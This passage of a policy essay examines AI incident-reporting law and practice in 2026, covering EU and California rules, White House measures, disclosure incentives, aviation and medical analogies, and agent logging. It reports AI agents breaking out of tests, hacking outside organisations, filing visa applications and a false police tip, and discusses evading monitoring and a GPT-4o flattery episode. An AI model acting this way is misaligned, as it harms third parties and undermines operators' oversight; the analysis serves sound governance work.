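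Arnold and Llerena's main complaint is that a company must have the facts about an event before it knows whether to report it. Deciding whether an event involved deception, or shows a higher risk of catastrophe, often takes an investigation, and a reporting law is supposed to provide the facts for that investigation. This problem seems to me the most serious defect in the definition, and it would remain even if legislators lowered the casualty figures.

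Afterwards, state senator Scott Wiener, whose broader bill Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. By late August, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

It is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the breach to the EU. Fischer and Presta doubt that it fits the definition of a serious incident, because it caused no death, no disruption of critical infrastructure, no violation of fundamental rights and no serious harm to property. The Commission has said that serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, but its guidance is not binding. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the breach was reportable but that future ones may not be.

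A further obstacle is that Article 55 applies only once a model is on the market. According to The Next Web, OpenAI says the model chiefly responsible was a research model it had never released. Arnold and Llerena name a second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, so this obstacle may not apply to the whole event. The Act also exempts research, testing and development on models not yet on the market. As MLex (2026) explains, this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but it is unclear how it applies when a model leaves a closed test and affects real systems.

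In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, one of whose models had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations that summer. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays more of the Euronews story, the AI Office judged the documents that the companies volunteered to be insufficient. It then sent formal requests for information about security, external evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. In this case, the AI Office has relied more on its power to request information than on the companies' duty to report incidents.

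OpenAI's other filings follow no obvious rule. It filed a serious incident report about a dormant German wiki that its agents had taken over, although Hennis could not find a part of the legal definition that the event clearly met. The Commission has not revealed when it received that report or which article OpenAI filed it under. But Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that, according to a Commission spokesperson, OpenAI filed no formal report after a later security incident known as RubyGems. A count of EU filings would therefore reflect OpenAI's legal caution as much as its agents' behavior.

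### Anthropic's models on government and police sites

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had taken unintended actions on live websites during testing and internal use, including submitting 20 visa applications to the US State Department and a false tip to the Philadelphia police.

| Event | When it happened | Whom Anthropic told, and when |
|---|---|---|
| Visa applications | One in May, 19 in August | State Department, 8 October |
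| False police tip | July | Philadelphia police, early October |

*Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) gives the dates of the visa applications. The department processed none of the applications and found no compromise of its systems.

No statute clearly required Anthropic to tell either agency. Nobody was hurt, which rules out most of California's definition, and public accounts don't describe a model deceiving Anthropic to evade its monitoring. New York's law had not yet taken effect. Fischer and Presta concluded on 30 November that no AI breakout had yet clearly met the threshold that the three states share.

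Even a broad duty to report might not have brought the police their warning much sooner, because a reporting deadline doesn't make a company check its logs faster. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), Anthropic detected the July tip only in late September. The police criticised a delay of roughly two months in detection and reporting, and nearly all of that time passed before Anthropic detected the tip. If the deadline runs from when a company becomes aware of an event, as it does under Article 73, Anthropic could have met a 15-day deadline and still have told the police in October.

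Without a clear duty to report, companies choose whom to tell and how. Fischer and Presta describe how OpenAI discovered that an agent had breached a statistics portal of Australia's Medicare, waited a month, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised. Google waited nearly two months to tell the public that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and did so when a newspaper asked. By comparison, notifying the State Department directly a day before publication looks fairly good.

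### Whether failures in testing count as incidents

Both events arose before release or away from customers, but the one involving Hugging Face was still an incident and not just a test result, because the agents harmed a company that was not taking part in any test. It also fits the OECD's definition, quoted by Sidhu and colleagues, which covers harm from the "development, use or malfunction" of a system.

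The visa applications are closer to a near miss, because they could foreseeably have caused trouble for an official or an applicant but apparently did not. The false tip is harder to classify, because someone may have spent time on it, and a false accusation can hurt a real person. I would call it an incident if it made any work for the police and a near miss otherwise.

The setting matters much more in law. The EU's exemption for research and testing could exclude such events altogether. California's definition excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, so unexpected deception during another evaluation can still qualify. California also asks large developers about risks from internal use, so its legislators evidently thought that models could be dangerous before release.

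Reporting failures in testing as well has a practical benefit, because they should be unusually easy to match to earlier test results. The developer already knows the exact model, the task and which safeguards it had switched on or off. Reports of ordinary incidents usually lack this information.

### The White House statement

The Super Intelligence Force is a White House task force on advanced AI, which the Trump administration prefers to call "super intelligence." On the day of Anthropic's disclosure, it declared that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm. Aydogan, citing Axios, writes that the statement called this a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. The statement specified no enforcement mechanism or penalty.

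At its first formal meeting, on 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of building a process for labs to report breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting. It gave itself 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to decide how the government should handle the technology.

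The press statement shouldn't be counted as a reporting law alongside SB 53, because press statements don't normally create legal duties and this one apparently cited no statute. At the end of November, seven weeks after the statement, Fischer and Presta still found no federal law that clearly requires companies to report breakouts. A developer that depends on the government's goodwill may comply anyway.

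The most detailed federal text is a set of voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and evaluation of AI agents. The standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA published it the day after the task force met. In Hoefer's summary, a "control incident" is one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits or oversight its operator put in place, even if nobody outside the developer notices any effect. A near miss falls short of this but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of it. The agencies set up channels for reporting both, and they exclude cases where the primary cause is an attacker directing the agent.

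On Hoefer's reading, the visa applications and the breach of Hugging Face both look like control incidents. The breach is also a cybersecurity incident, with Hugging Face as its target. The hypothetical rent agent, which cost a tenant a loan payment, probably falls outside the definition because no policy or control prohibited it from charging twice. The federal definition covers agents that overstep their limits, but much of the harm recorded in the public databases comes from systems that did not overstep any.

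Federal reporting could eventually replace some state reporting. According to the statutory text at CounselStack, SB 53 allows Cal OES to designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents whose reporting standards are at least substantially equivalent to its own. A developer that complied with a designated federal standard would also meet California's reporting requirements. Since guidance documents can qualify, whatever Michael's process produces might affect reporting in California even if Congress never passes a law.

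### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief that Zaheed Kara wrote for the research organisation in September 2026, argues that current laws neither bring such events to light nor ensure that anyone learns from them. The public heard about the recent ones from outside researchers, government evaluators, breached companies and the developers' own announcements. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds, since reports to California are confidential and outsiders would not see them. But the state's answer on Hugging Face suggests that confidential filings are not making up the difference. The brief recommends:

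1. extending mandatory reporting to near misses
2. covering incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use
3. requiring independent investigation of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses
4. requiring more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever runs it
5. specifying which data developers must preserve
6. piloting safe harbours, which promise reduced penalties for early and candid reports
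7. requiring developers to plan repairs, checking that they carry them out, and sharing the lessons across the industry

The first two recommendations would have made the largest difference to the events of 2026. Together they would probably have made reporting the visa applications mandatory, and they would have settled most of the argument about whether the Hugging Face breach counted. Tracing agents is also important, because a developer that hasn't recognised its own agent can't report what it did, even if the law requires it to. For five days the public knew that an autonomous agent had attacked Hugging Face but not whose it was. Recommendation 7 addresses a gap in the EU's rules, which allowed OpenAI to notify the AI Office without sharing what it learned with other developers.

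### The case against reporting more

A wider reporting duty also has drawbacks. Sidhu and colleagues say automated monitors already produce more alerts than people can easily sort, and they expect it to get harder to catch incidents without overloading staff as systems grow. A&O Shearman raises the related problem that companies must report the same event under several laws, which leads to fatigue.

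Suppose one developer's agents complete a million tasks a day, and in one task in 10,000 the agent does something outside its instructions that could foreseeably have caused harm. That would be 36,500 near misses a year. If an official spent one hour on each, this one developer's reports would occupy about 20 people full time, more than half of the AI Office's 36-person unit. Officials could easily overlook the few reports that deserved a week's attention.

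Badly designed reporting duties can also discourage companies from looking for problems. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a company must report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and no rule sets a minimum standard for the assessment, the company has a reason to do a poor one or none. Near-miss reporting could similarly discourage monitoring, because a company can't report what it never detected. Hoefer notes that a frank account of what failed, and who knew about it, would be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

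These objections apply to requiring a full report on every event, which most advocates of wider reporting don't propose. Arnold and Llerena would vary the reporting requirements with the event. If reporting quickly would interfere with containing the problem, a company would send a simple notice and give details later. Less urgent events could go into periodic reports, and companies could anonymise and combine some of them. In the calculation above, the developer would file perhaps four quarterly tables grouping 36,500 events by type, plus a handful of detailed accounts. The tables would be more useful if they included the number of tasks, because officials could then calculate rates.

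Someone would still have to decide which events deserve the detailed account. The federal definition of a control incident relies on the word "significant" to make that distinction, and two companies could easily interpret it differently. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on implementing SB 53, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues write that the sorting of incident information is one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. They also want the state to ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents. Arnold and Llerena would let agencies adjust the reporting categories by regulation, so that officials could drop a type of event once they understood it and add another when something unexpected happened.

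## What makes companies and individuals report fully and truthfully?

A developer usually learns about a failure before any regulator does, so a reporting duty works only if the developer decides to comply. Governments can influence that decision by making disclosure less burdensome or concealment riskier. Aviation, road safety and medicine have tried both for decades, and some of their methods suit AI better than others.

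### A model of the decision

Suppose a company finds out about an incident that nobody outside has noticed. It can disclose the incident at a cost C, or stay silent and risk discovery. Let p be the chance of discovery, and P everything that discovery would add to the company's costs, including the penalty for hiding. A company that cares only about money stays silent when

C > p × P

In a hypothetical case, disclosing an incident would cost a company $2 million: $0.9 million in lost customers, $0.8 million in fines and damages, and $0.3 million in staff time. If the company hides the incident, there is a 10% chance that it will be discovered, which would cost $8 million. The expected cost of hiding it is therefore $0.8 million, less than the $2 million cost of disclosure, so the company hides it. The table shows how four measures would change this calculation.

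| Measure | Cost of disclosing | Chance of discovery | Expected cost of hiding | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0m | 10% | $0.8m | Hide |
| Confidential reporting | $1.1m | 10% | $0.8m | Hide |
| Safe harbour | $1.2m | 10% | $0.8m | Hide |
| Confidential reporting and safe harbour | $0.3m | 10% | $0.8m | Disclose |
| Audits | $2.0m | 30% | $2.4m | Disclose |
| Whistleblower protection | $2.0m | About 1 in 3 | $2.7m | Disclose |

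Confidentiality prevents the loss of customers, and a safe harbour prevents fines and damages. With these numbers, neither is enough on its own to make a company report. Audits don't change the cost of disclosing, but they make an undisclosed incident more likely to be discovered.

Whistleblower protection also gives companies a reason to report, because it raises the chance that a hidden incident will be discovered. Suppose 20 employees know about an incident and each has a 0.5% chance of telling an outsider, independently of the others. The chance that at least one tells is 1 − 0.995²⁰, or about 10%. If protection against dismissal raises each employee's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one tells rises to about 33%.

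Larger fines do little to encourage reporting while discovery remains unlikely. In this example, California's maximum fine of $1 million per violation would add only $100,000 to the expected cost of hiding an incident.

The model leaves out companies that never looked for the incident and companies that report because they think they should. It also assumes that a company reports everything or nothing. In practice, a company can make the same calculation for each fact, so it might disclose that its agent attacked somebody but omit that a test had predicted the attack.

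Events in 2026 fit the model reasonably well. *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AI companies often disclosed their agents' breakouts weeks or months late, sometimes only after independent researchers had found them. But slow detection explains part of the delay, as it did with the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police.

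### Lessons from aviation

NASA runs the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which collects voluntary reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots, air traffic controllers and others. NASA removes the names before sharing a report. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which can suspend a pilot's licence, agrees not to impose that penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This immunity doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

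This design encourages pilots to report even when they are unlikely to be caught. Often only the pilot knows about a near miss, so the chance of discovery is close to zero and even a huge fine would hardly matter. The immunity still gives the pilot a reason to report, because it protects them if the FAA hears about the mistake from somebody else.

Gailmard, Spence and colleagues compare 11 reporting systems in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, a 2025 Stanford paper, and credit this approach with significantly improving aviation's safety culture. Their source is a NASA report on its own programme, not an independent evaluation.

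Because ASRS relies on voluntary reports, it can't produce valid estimates of how often anything happens, and neither can the AI incident databases. The reports can still justify a fix, such as replacing a confusing runway sign after a hundred reports about it.

Voluntary reporting can be nearly complete when people have little to lose by it. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, a review by Wei and Heim of nine safety-critical industries, cites an estimate that the FAA's systems received reports of 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife. Pilots aren't blamed for these collisions, which also leave evidence that several people can see. At least ten other systems fed reports into the central one. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added information to another 7% that also came from other sources.

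### Lessons from car crashes and medicine

The US requires developers of automated driving systems to report crashes. Gailmard and colleagues describe an order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) that set a one-day deadline, which NHTSA has since relaxed. The quick reports helped the agency find software faults and issue timely recall notices. NHTSA doesn't collect mileage under the order, so anyone who wants to calculate a crash rate needs exposure data from another source.

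Compulsory crash reporting has the advantage that crashes are hard to hide, because other drivers, the police and insurers often know about them. Companies can hide the details more easily. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her and then dragged her while pulling over. Cruise's report to NHTSA left out the dragging. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. California's suspension of its driverless permits, partly for withholding information, hurt the company much more.

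US drug manufacturers must report adverse events to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), while doctors and patients can choose whether to. In a 2006 review of 37 studies from several countries, Hazell and Shakir found that a median of 94% of adverse drug reactions went unreported.

Reporting a drug's side effect takes time, the doctor may not be sure that the drug was responsible, and usually nothing happens to a doctor who doesn't report. Fear of lawsuits can't fully explain why doctors fail to report, because they are often not to blame for the side effect. Legal immunity alone would therefore probably not persuade busy people to report AI failures either.

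Medicine partly makes up for missing reports by looking for harm directly. The Vaccine Safety Datalink repeatedly tests incoming health data for signs of side effects. An academic project called RADAR investigates suspicious cases. Gailmard and colleagues report that it found reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and passive reporting had missed. Some of its findings led to new label warnings. For AI, the nearest equivalent is to search activity logs for failures that nobody has reported.

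### Which features carry over to AI

The most useful feature to copy from ASRS is that reports go to a body that can't punish the reporter. Wei and Heim explain that a reporting system can aim to learn from failures or to hold someone responsible for them, but that few systems achieve both because the aims call for opposite designs. A company won't voluntarily report its mistakes to the agency that would fine it for them. Wei and Heim suggest that a government with both aims may need separate systems.

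Aviation's practice of collecting reports from several groups of people can also be applied to AI agents. The FAA has at least eight voluntary reporting programmes, for groups that include flight attendants, technicians and airport staff. For an AI agent, the equivalent groups would be the developer's employees, the deployer's employees and the people affected by the agent's actions. Each group sees things that the others miss, and a developer that expects the deployer to report an incident has less reason to withhold its own report.

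Immunity is harder to transfer from aviation to AI. The FAA can promise not to take away a pilot's licence in exchange for a report. Engineers at AI companies have no equivalent to lose, and developers generally don't need a licence to train models. Developers fear lawsuits and lost sales, and a regulator can't promise to prevent either.

Anonymity also offers less protection in a small industry. A pilot's report could have come from any of thousands of people, but only a handful of companies could have written a report about a frontier model breaking out of a cybersecurity evaluation. Removing the developer's name would do little to hide its identity from a competitor or a journalist.

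AI failures are also often hard to recognise. Gailmard and colleagues point out that a report can be useful only if the reporter can tell that something reportable has happened. A driver knows when a car has crashed, but a job applicant rejected by a faulty model may never know that a model was involved.

### Mandatory, voluntary and hybrid designs

Some voluntary channels for reporting AI incidents already exist. According to Anti-Corruption Report's *From CEO Deepfakes to AI Slop, AI Incident Tracking Ramps Up*, the non-profit MITRE runs a site where companies can confidentially report attacks such as tampering with a model. The company is the victim in most of these cases, so it risks relatively little by reporting them. It risks more by admitting that its own model hurt someone, and a purely voluntary channel will probably receive fewer such admissions.

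Supporters of a national database want a wider range of reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, for a database where companies could report incidents and warn the government of new threats.

A purely mandatory system would require companies to disclose events they would rather not admit, but only events that the law can define. Gailmard and colleagues also warn that broad or ambiguous duties can overwhelm an agency with poor reports. Most detailed proposals therefore combine mandatory and voluntary reporting.

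Dixon and Frase, in CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, propose mandatory reporting of covered incidents to an independent outside body, such as a government agency or professional association, alongside other reporting channels. In their "federated" framework, government, industry and non-profits would run their own systems but use a common reporting standard. That standard is probably the most valuable part for comparing incidents with earlier tests, because reports from different places could use the same names for the same failures.

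Gailmard and colleagues would base reporting duties on how severe an event is and who knows most about it. Core developers would have to report a short list of severe events, including safety-critical failures and security breaches. Reporting would be voluntary for less serious events and for everyone else. The list would grow as the agencies gained experience, following the example of the FDA's Sentinel programme, which started small. Where possible, reports would go through existing agencies, so a medical device failure would be reported to the FDA.

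Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that this plan's short list concentrates scarce resources on more speculative harms and leaves familiar ones, such as bias, to voluntary reporting. The plan also sends many reports to agencies that can punish the reporter, which Wei and Heim warn against for voluntary reports. Safe harbours would reduce the conflict between collecting reports and punishing reporters, but a separate recipient, as NASA is in aviation, would avoid it.

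All three proposals work best when an identifiable company is responsible for the system. Matias and Zhang (2026) argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* for independent reporting that also covers openly available models and the agents people build from them. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto who showed in June 2026 that local AI models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. No developer would have logs of such a worm or feel any pressure to report it, so most reports would have to come from victims and security researchers.

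### Four incidents in 307

US-listed companies must already tell investors about important events, so researchers can check whether a general duty of disclosure leads companies to disclose AI incidents. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) compared the AI Incident Database with companies' filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

The study started with 1,389 incidents dated from 2019 to 2026 and matched 307 of them to a US-listed company. For each match, it searched the company's annual, quarterly and event-driven reports over the following 12 months and recorded the most specific disclosure.

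| Most specific disclosure | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The incident itself | 4 | 1.3% |
| Only a resulting lawsuit, investigation or similar consequence | 3 | 1.0% |
| Only general language about that kind of technology or harm | 278 | 90.6% |
| Nothing related | 22 | 7.2% |

The general language matched both the technology and the type of harm in only 84 of the 278 cases. For example, a company whose chatbot gave dangerous medical advice might have warned investors about chatbots or about physical safety, but not both.

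The four specific disclosures came from three companies. Zillow reported about $304 million in charges for closing a business that used an algorithm to buy and sell homes. General Motors made two disclosures, including one of a $478 million restructuring charge for Cruise. Meta disclosed a lawsuit by name. The incidents disclosed to investors had mostly cost a lot of money or led to formal legal proceedings. None of the 57 incidents involving errors by generative AI was among them.

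The result doesn't depend much on the details of the method. A second coder disagreed with all three classifications in the lawsuit category, and a review moved one of them into the first row, which would bring the number of specific disclosures to five. Chincholikar and Chawla also had the filings for 40 of the other incidents read in full rather than searched by keyword, and found no missed disclosures. A sample of that size is still consistent with a miss rate of up to about 7%, or roughly 20 incidents if it applied to all 300. Even then, more than 90% of the incidents would lack a specific disclosure.

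However, the study doesn't show that companies concealed anything. All 307 incidents were already in a public database, mostly because journalists had covered them. The study also doesn't show that anyone broke the law. Companies have to tell investors what a reasonable investor would consider important, and one bad chatbot answer rarely matters to the value of Alphabet, which accounted for 86 of the incidents. The study excluded 243 incidents at private companies, so it provides little evidence about developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

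A duty to disclose important risks leads companies to make statements about risks. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (2025), an analysis of over 30,000 filings, found that the share of companies mentioning AI risk rose from 4% in 2020 to over 43% in 2024, but many of the mentions were generic. Judged by such statements, companies would seem far more open about their failures than they are.

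In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) propose that the SEC define which AI incidents are material, as part of a package modelled on its 2023 rule for cybersecurity incidents. Their examples include systematic model failures and errors that require widespread remedies for customers. This definition would probably make disclosures more specific, but companies would still have to report only incidents that matter to investors. They would leave out a near miss that cost nothing, even if it revealed a lot about a pre-deployment test.

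### Whom the White House wants to protect

In October 2026 the White House task force on advanced AI told developers that they must report incidents. A month later it tried to reduce the legal risk of reporting. *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (Eastland, 2026) reports, citing an unnamed official, that officials at a meeting on 12 November urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for at least 12 months so that AI companies would report critical incidents.

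Constantin's account of the same meeting, based on a statement to Reuters, instead describes national standards for AI developers to report safety incidents and, separately, a way for banks, energy firms and other critical infrastructure providers to admit vulnerabilities and attacks without legal consequences. In that version, the legal relief would go to the victims of AI-enabled attacks rather than to developers.

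A White House memo of 7 December largely resolves the disagreement. It instructs agencies to review their policies on "cybersecurity vulnerabilities, incidents, and reporting" (quoted in Geller, 2026, *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*). A Korean article citing Bloomberg says the memo covers individuals and companies that voluntarily report a vulnerability or incident to help repair or prevent damage (정, 2026, *美, AI 해킹 위협 대응⋯자진 신고 기업 법적 책임 완화 추진*). The News International says the request is aimed particularly at essential industries such as power, water and health (2026, *White House sends urgent message to private sector over cyber threat information*).

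On these accounts, the relief depends on the kind of problem reported, whatever kind of company reports it. Victims of attacks clearly qualify. An AI developer would qualify if it reported a cybersecurity problem, such as a vulnerability in its own systems, but not if it reported that its chatbot had encouraged self-harm. The memo would also not cover a report about the invented rent-collecting agent that overcharged a tenant.

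The hard case is a developer whose own agent attacks someone else, as OpenAI's did when it broke into Hugging Face. Stan (2026), in *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*, describes the memo as covering threats that companies face, which suggests it was meant for victims. But Stan also writes that a company could gain protection from legal exposure arising from an incident it reports. Agencies will have to decide whether that protection covers incidents the company caused.

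The memo alone doesn't yet protect anyone. It gives agencies 12 months to encourage sharing and propose ways to reduce liability, and companies remain responsible for fixing what they report. A presidential memo also can't cancel private lawsuits or bind state prosecutors. Congress can offer broader protection, as it did in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, but 정 reports that the act was due to expire on 11 December.

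Meanwhile, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating the companies that the task force wanted to encourage. CBS News reported in October that the FTC had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, reportedly seeking documents on safety incidents. The investigation began in the summer, so Anthropic's October disclosure of unintended actions on government and police websites can't have caused it, but the disclosure did give investigators a list of events to ask about.

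A government can investigate companies and still forgive those that report. In the model, hiding an incident should cost a company a lot and disclosing it should cost little, and investigations raise the cost of hiding. But a company that reports to one part of the government must trust other parts not to use the report against it. In the invented example, confidentiality and a safe harbour together cut the cost of disclosing to $0.3 million. If the company thinks there is a 75% chance that the FTC will ignore the safe harbour and impose the $0.8 million, the expected cost rises to $0.9 million, and the company goes back to hiding the incident.

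A credible safe harbour would need to name the agencies it binds, and those agencies would need to agree in advance. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has such an agreement, because the FAA, which would otherwise impose the penalties, promised not to.

### Making reports worth reading

A company can meet a deadline with a report that contains almost no information, as California's brief summaries show. To match an incident to a test, a reader would also need to know which configuration failed and what task it was working on.

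A regulator that accepts an incomplete first report, as the EU does, could keep the case open until the company explains the cause and what it has changed. GovAI argues that the Hugging Face investigations found concrete lessons but left important questions unanswered because their scope was limited and voluntary. It recommends independent investigations of serious events, which would help because the company would no longer choose which questions to answer.

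Penalties for empty reports are harder to design, because if a regulator punishes omissions too readily, companies will attach every document they have and bury the important one. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour for companies that report promptly and transparently, provided there was no wilful negligence or misconduct. A regulator could limit that protection to the facts in the report. A company that admitted a breakout but omitted an earlier warning would then be protected for the breakout but not for the warning. This gives companies a reason to include embarrassing facts, without requiring officials to judge whether a report is long enough.

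Companies and individuals also need to see that their reports have an effect. Gailmard and colleagues suggest rewarding companies that report with industry-wide data, comparisons with their peers or technical support. They cite a pilot in which the US cybersecurity agency CISA warned over 7,600 organisations about vulnerabilities, which led to more than 3 million vulnerabilities being repaired. Similarly, an AI developer might report an agent's failure more readily if it received early warning of failures at other companies in return.

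Feedback to an individual can be as simple as a message saying that the company reproduced the fault. Doctors and users who never hear back have little reason to spend time on a second report.

### When a test result becomes evidence

Linking incidents to earlier tests gives developers another reason not to report, because the link can show that they knew about a danger. In the invented rent case, the developer had recorded the double charging as a minor fault before release. That record is probably the most valuable document in the case for a tenant's lawyer. Linking would put it in the same row as the incident, whereas the lawyer might otherwise have to find it among thousands of test results.

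A developer may test less if it expects to pay higher damages when its own records contain a warning. Suppose a free test would let it reduce the chance of a serious harm from 4% to 1%. If the harm happens, a court awards $1 million when the developer had no warning and $5 million when its records contain one. Expected damages are $40,000 without the test and $50,000 with it. A developer that looked only at damages would skip the test, even though it cuts the chance of harm by three-quarters.

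A company could also run a test without clearly recording the result. Something similar happens after data breaches. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods interviewed lawyers, insurers and investigators for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a final report or recommend improvements, for fear that the documents would end up in court. This protected the companies in litigation but made it harder to learn how to prevent the next breach.

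US law has dealt with related problems. Courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a repair made after an accident to prove negligence, because companies might otherwise hesitate to make repairs. Plaintiffs suing over a plane crash can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about its cause as evidence, but they can use the underlying facts.

A law on linked AI records could take the same approach. It could bar plaintiffs from using the match between an incident and a test, but still let them obtain the test result through the usual legal process. The developer would then face roughly the same legal risk as before anyone linked the records. A broader privilege that also covered the test result would encourage franker testing, but it would protect developers that saw a serious warning and ignored it, which are the ones victims have the best reason to sue.

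Protecting the match would not remove the original incentive to avoid testing. To remove it, courts or legislators would have to make skipping tests more expensive, for example by treating the failure to run a standard test as negligence. In the example above, if a court also awarded $5 million when the developer had skipped the test, expected damages would be $200,000 without the test, four times as much as with it.

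## What should activity logs capture, and how long should they be kept?

A company can report only what it recorded about an incident. Slides on incident response posted by the US standards body NIST list records that organisations using AI tend to lack, including prompts and outputs, the history of model versions and traces of agents' decisions. Nobody can collect these records after the incident, so a company must decide what to log, and how long to keep the logs, before it knows which run somebody will want to investigate.

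### One agent run, step by step

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the invented rent-collecting agent charged a tenant €900 four times for one month's rent. The table shows that run, with a few details added.

| Step | What to log | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks the agent to collect the month's rent | The request, its time and its sender | Whether anybody asked for repeated charges |
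| The software adds the system prompt and calls the model | The prompt's full text, the exact model version and the settings | Whether the standing instructions covered failed payments |
| The agent gets access to the payment tool | Its permissions, spending limits and credentials | Whether it had more access than the task needed |
| The agent looks up the tenant | The ledger page as it stood at that moment | Whether the ledger gave the right amount |
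| The model plans the charge | Its output, and its reasoning text if available | Whether it considered checking for an earlier charge |
| A safeguard checks the amount | The rule, what the safeguard checked and its decision | Why the safeguard let the charge through |
| The clerk approves the charge | What the clerk saw, and when | Whether the approval covered one charge or several |
| The agent calls the payment tool | Every call in full, including repeats | Whether the calls were identical |
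| The tool times out | The response or error, or the lack of one | What the agent had to go on when it tried again |
| Money leaves the tenant's account | The payment service's own record | How many charges took effect |

The last row is easy to forget because it covers what happens outside the AI system. The agent's transcript might show three time-outs and then a confirmation, which looks like one successful payment. Only the payment service's record shows that the tenant paid four times. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, therefore recommend that developers record a tool's state before, during and after an agent uses it, such as the contents of a shopping cart.

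Safeguards need to log every check, even when they block nothing. Suppose the company's software stops any charge above €2,000. It would pass each of the four €900 charges, although they add up to €3,600. If it logged only blocked charges, the investigator couldn't tell whether the check had failed or had never run. Four entries marked "passed" would show that it ran every time and checked each charge separately.

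Logs need to include a copy of any retrieved content, because the linked page may change before anyone investigates. A tool's instructions need to be saved for the same reason, and Ezell and colleagues suggest that incident reports link to archived versions from the time of the event.

Some evidence may never reach the developer. If a browser agent's log consists of snapshots, it may not show whether the user or the agent accepted a data-collection policy in an earlier session. Users may be the only ones who know which accounts they connected or what software was on their machines. Ezell and colleagues suggest asking users to volunteer this information, as many software companies do after a crash.

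Investigators also need to know about decisions people made before the run. Sidhu and colleagues include design changes after release, documented safeguards and the chain of approvals. In the rent case, a record of who set the €2,000 limit, and what risk they had in mind, could explain more than the agent's transcript.

### Matching causes to records

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into three groups. They borrow the approach from safety research in fields such as aviation, where investigators trace an accident from an organisation's practices down to one person's mistake.

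System factors are features of an agent that stay the same from one use to the next, such as its training data and feedback, learning methods, system prompt and scaffolding (the code that passes information between the model, the user and the tools). In April 2025, an OpenAI update made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said that several changes had looked beneficial individually but may have caused the problem in combination. A user's conversation would show the flattery, but tracing it to those changes requires a record of what OpenAI altered.

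Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use, such as an ambiguous request, an unavailable tool or a web page containing malicious instructions. Ezell and colleagues describe a customer-support agent that usually looks up a customer's orders but gives generic advice when it has reached its look-up limit.

Cognitive errors are failures in how the agent carries out the task. There are four types: failing to notice an input (observation), failing to grasp what it means for the task (understanding), choosing a poor action (decision-making), and carrying out the chosen action incorrectly (action execution). Ezell and colleagues define these errors by the agent's observable behaviour, without assuming that it thinks as people do.

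The same four charges could have any of these causes:

| Possible cause | Group | Record that could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The scaffolding resent the charge automatically after each time-out | System | Scaffolding logs, compared with the model's output |
| A model update made repeated actions more common | System | Model version and change log |
| The clerk had written "keep trying until it works" | Contextual | User request |
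| The payment tool accepted duplicate charges | Contextual | Tool version, documentation and payment records |
| The agent overlooked a notice that the payment was pending | Cognitive (observation) | Tool response and the agent's next steps |
| The agent treated a missing confirmation as a failed payment | Cognitive (understanding) | Reasoning text and next action |
| The agent noted that the payment might have succeeded but charged again | Cognitive (decision-making) | Reasoning text and next action |
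| The agent left out the code that marks a call as a repeat | Cognitive (action execution) | Full text of each call |

The first row matters most to whoever has to fix the fault. If the scaffolding repeated the charge, the model requested it only once, and retraining the model would not fix the problem. If the log recorded four calls but not which component made them, the developer could try to fix the wrong component.

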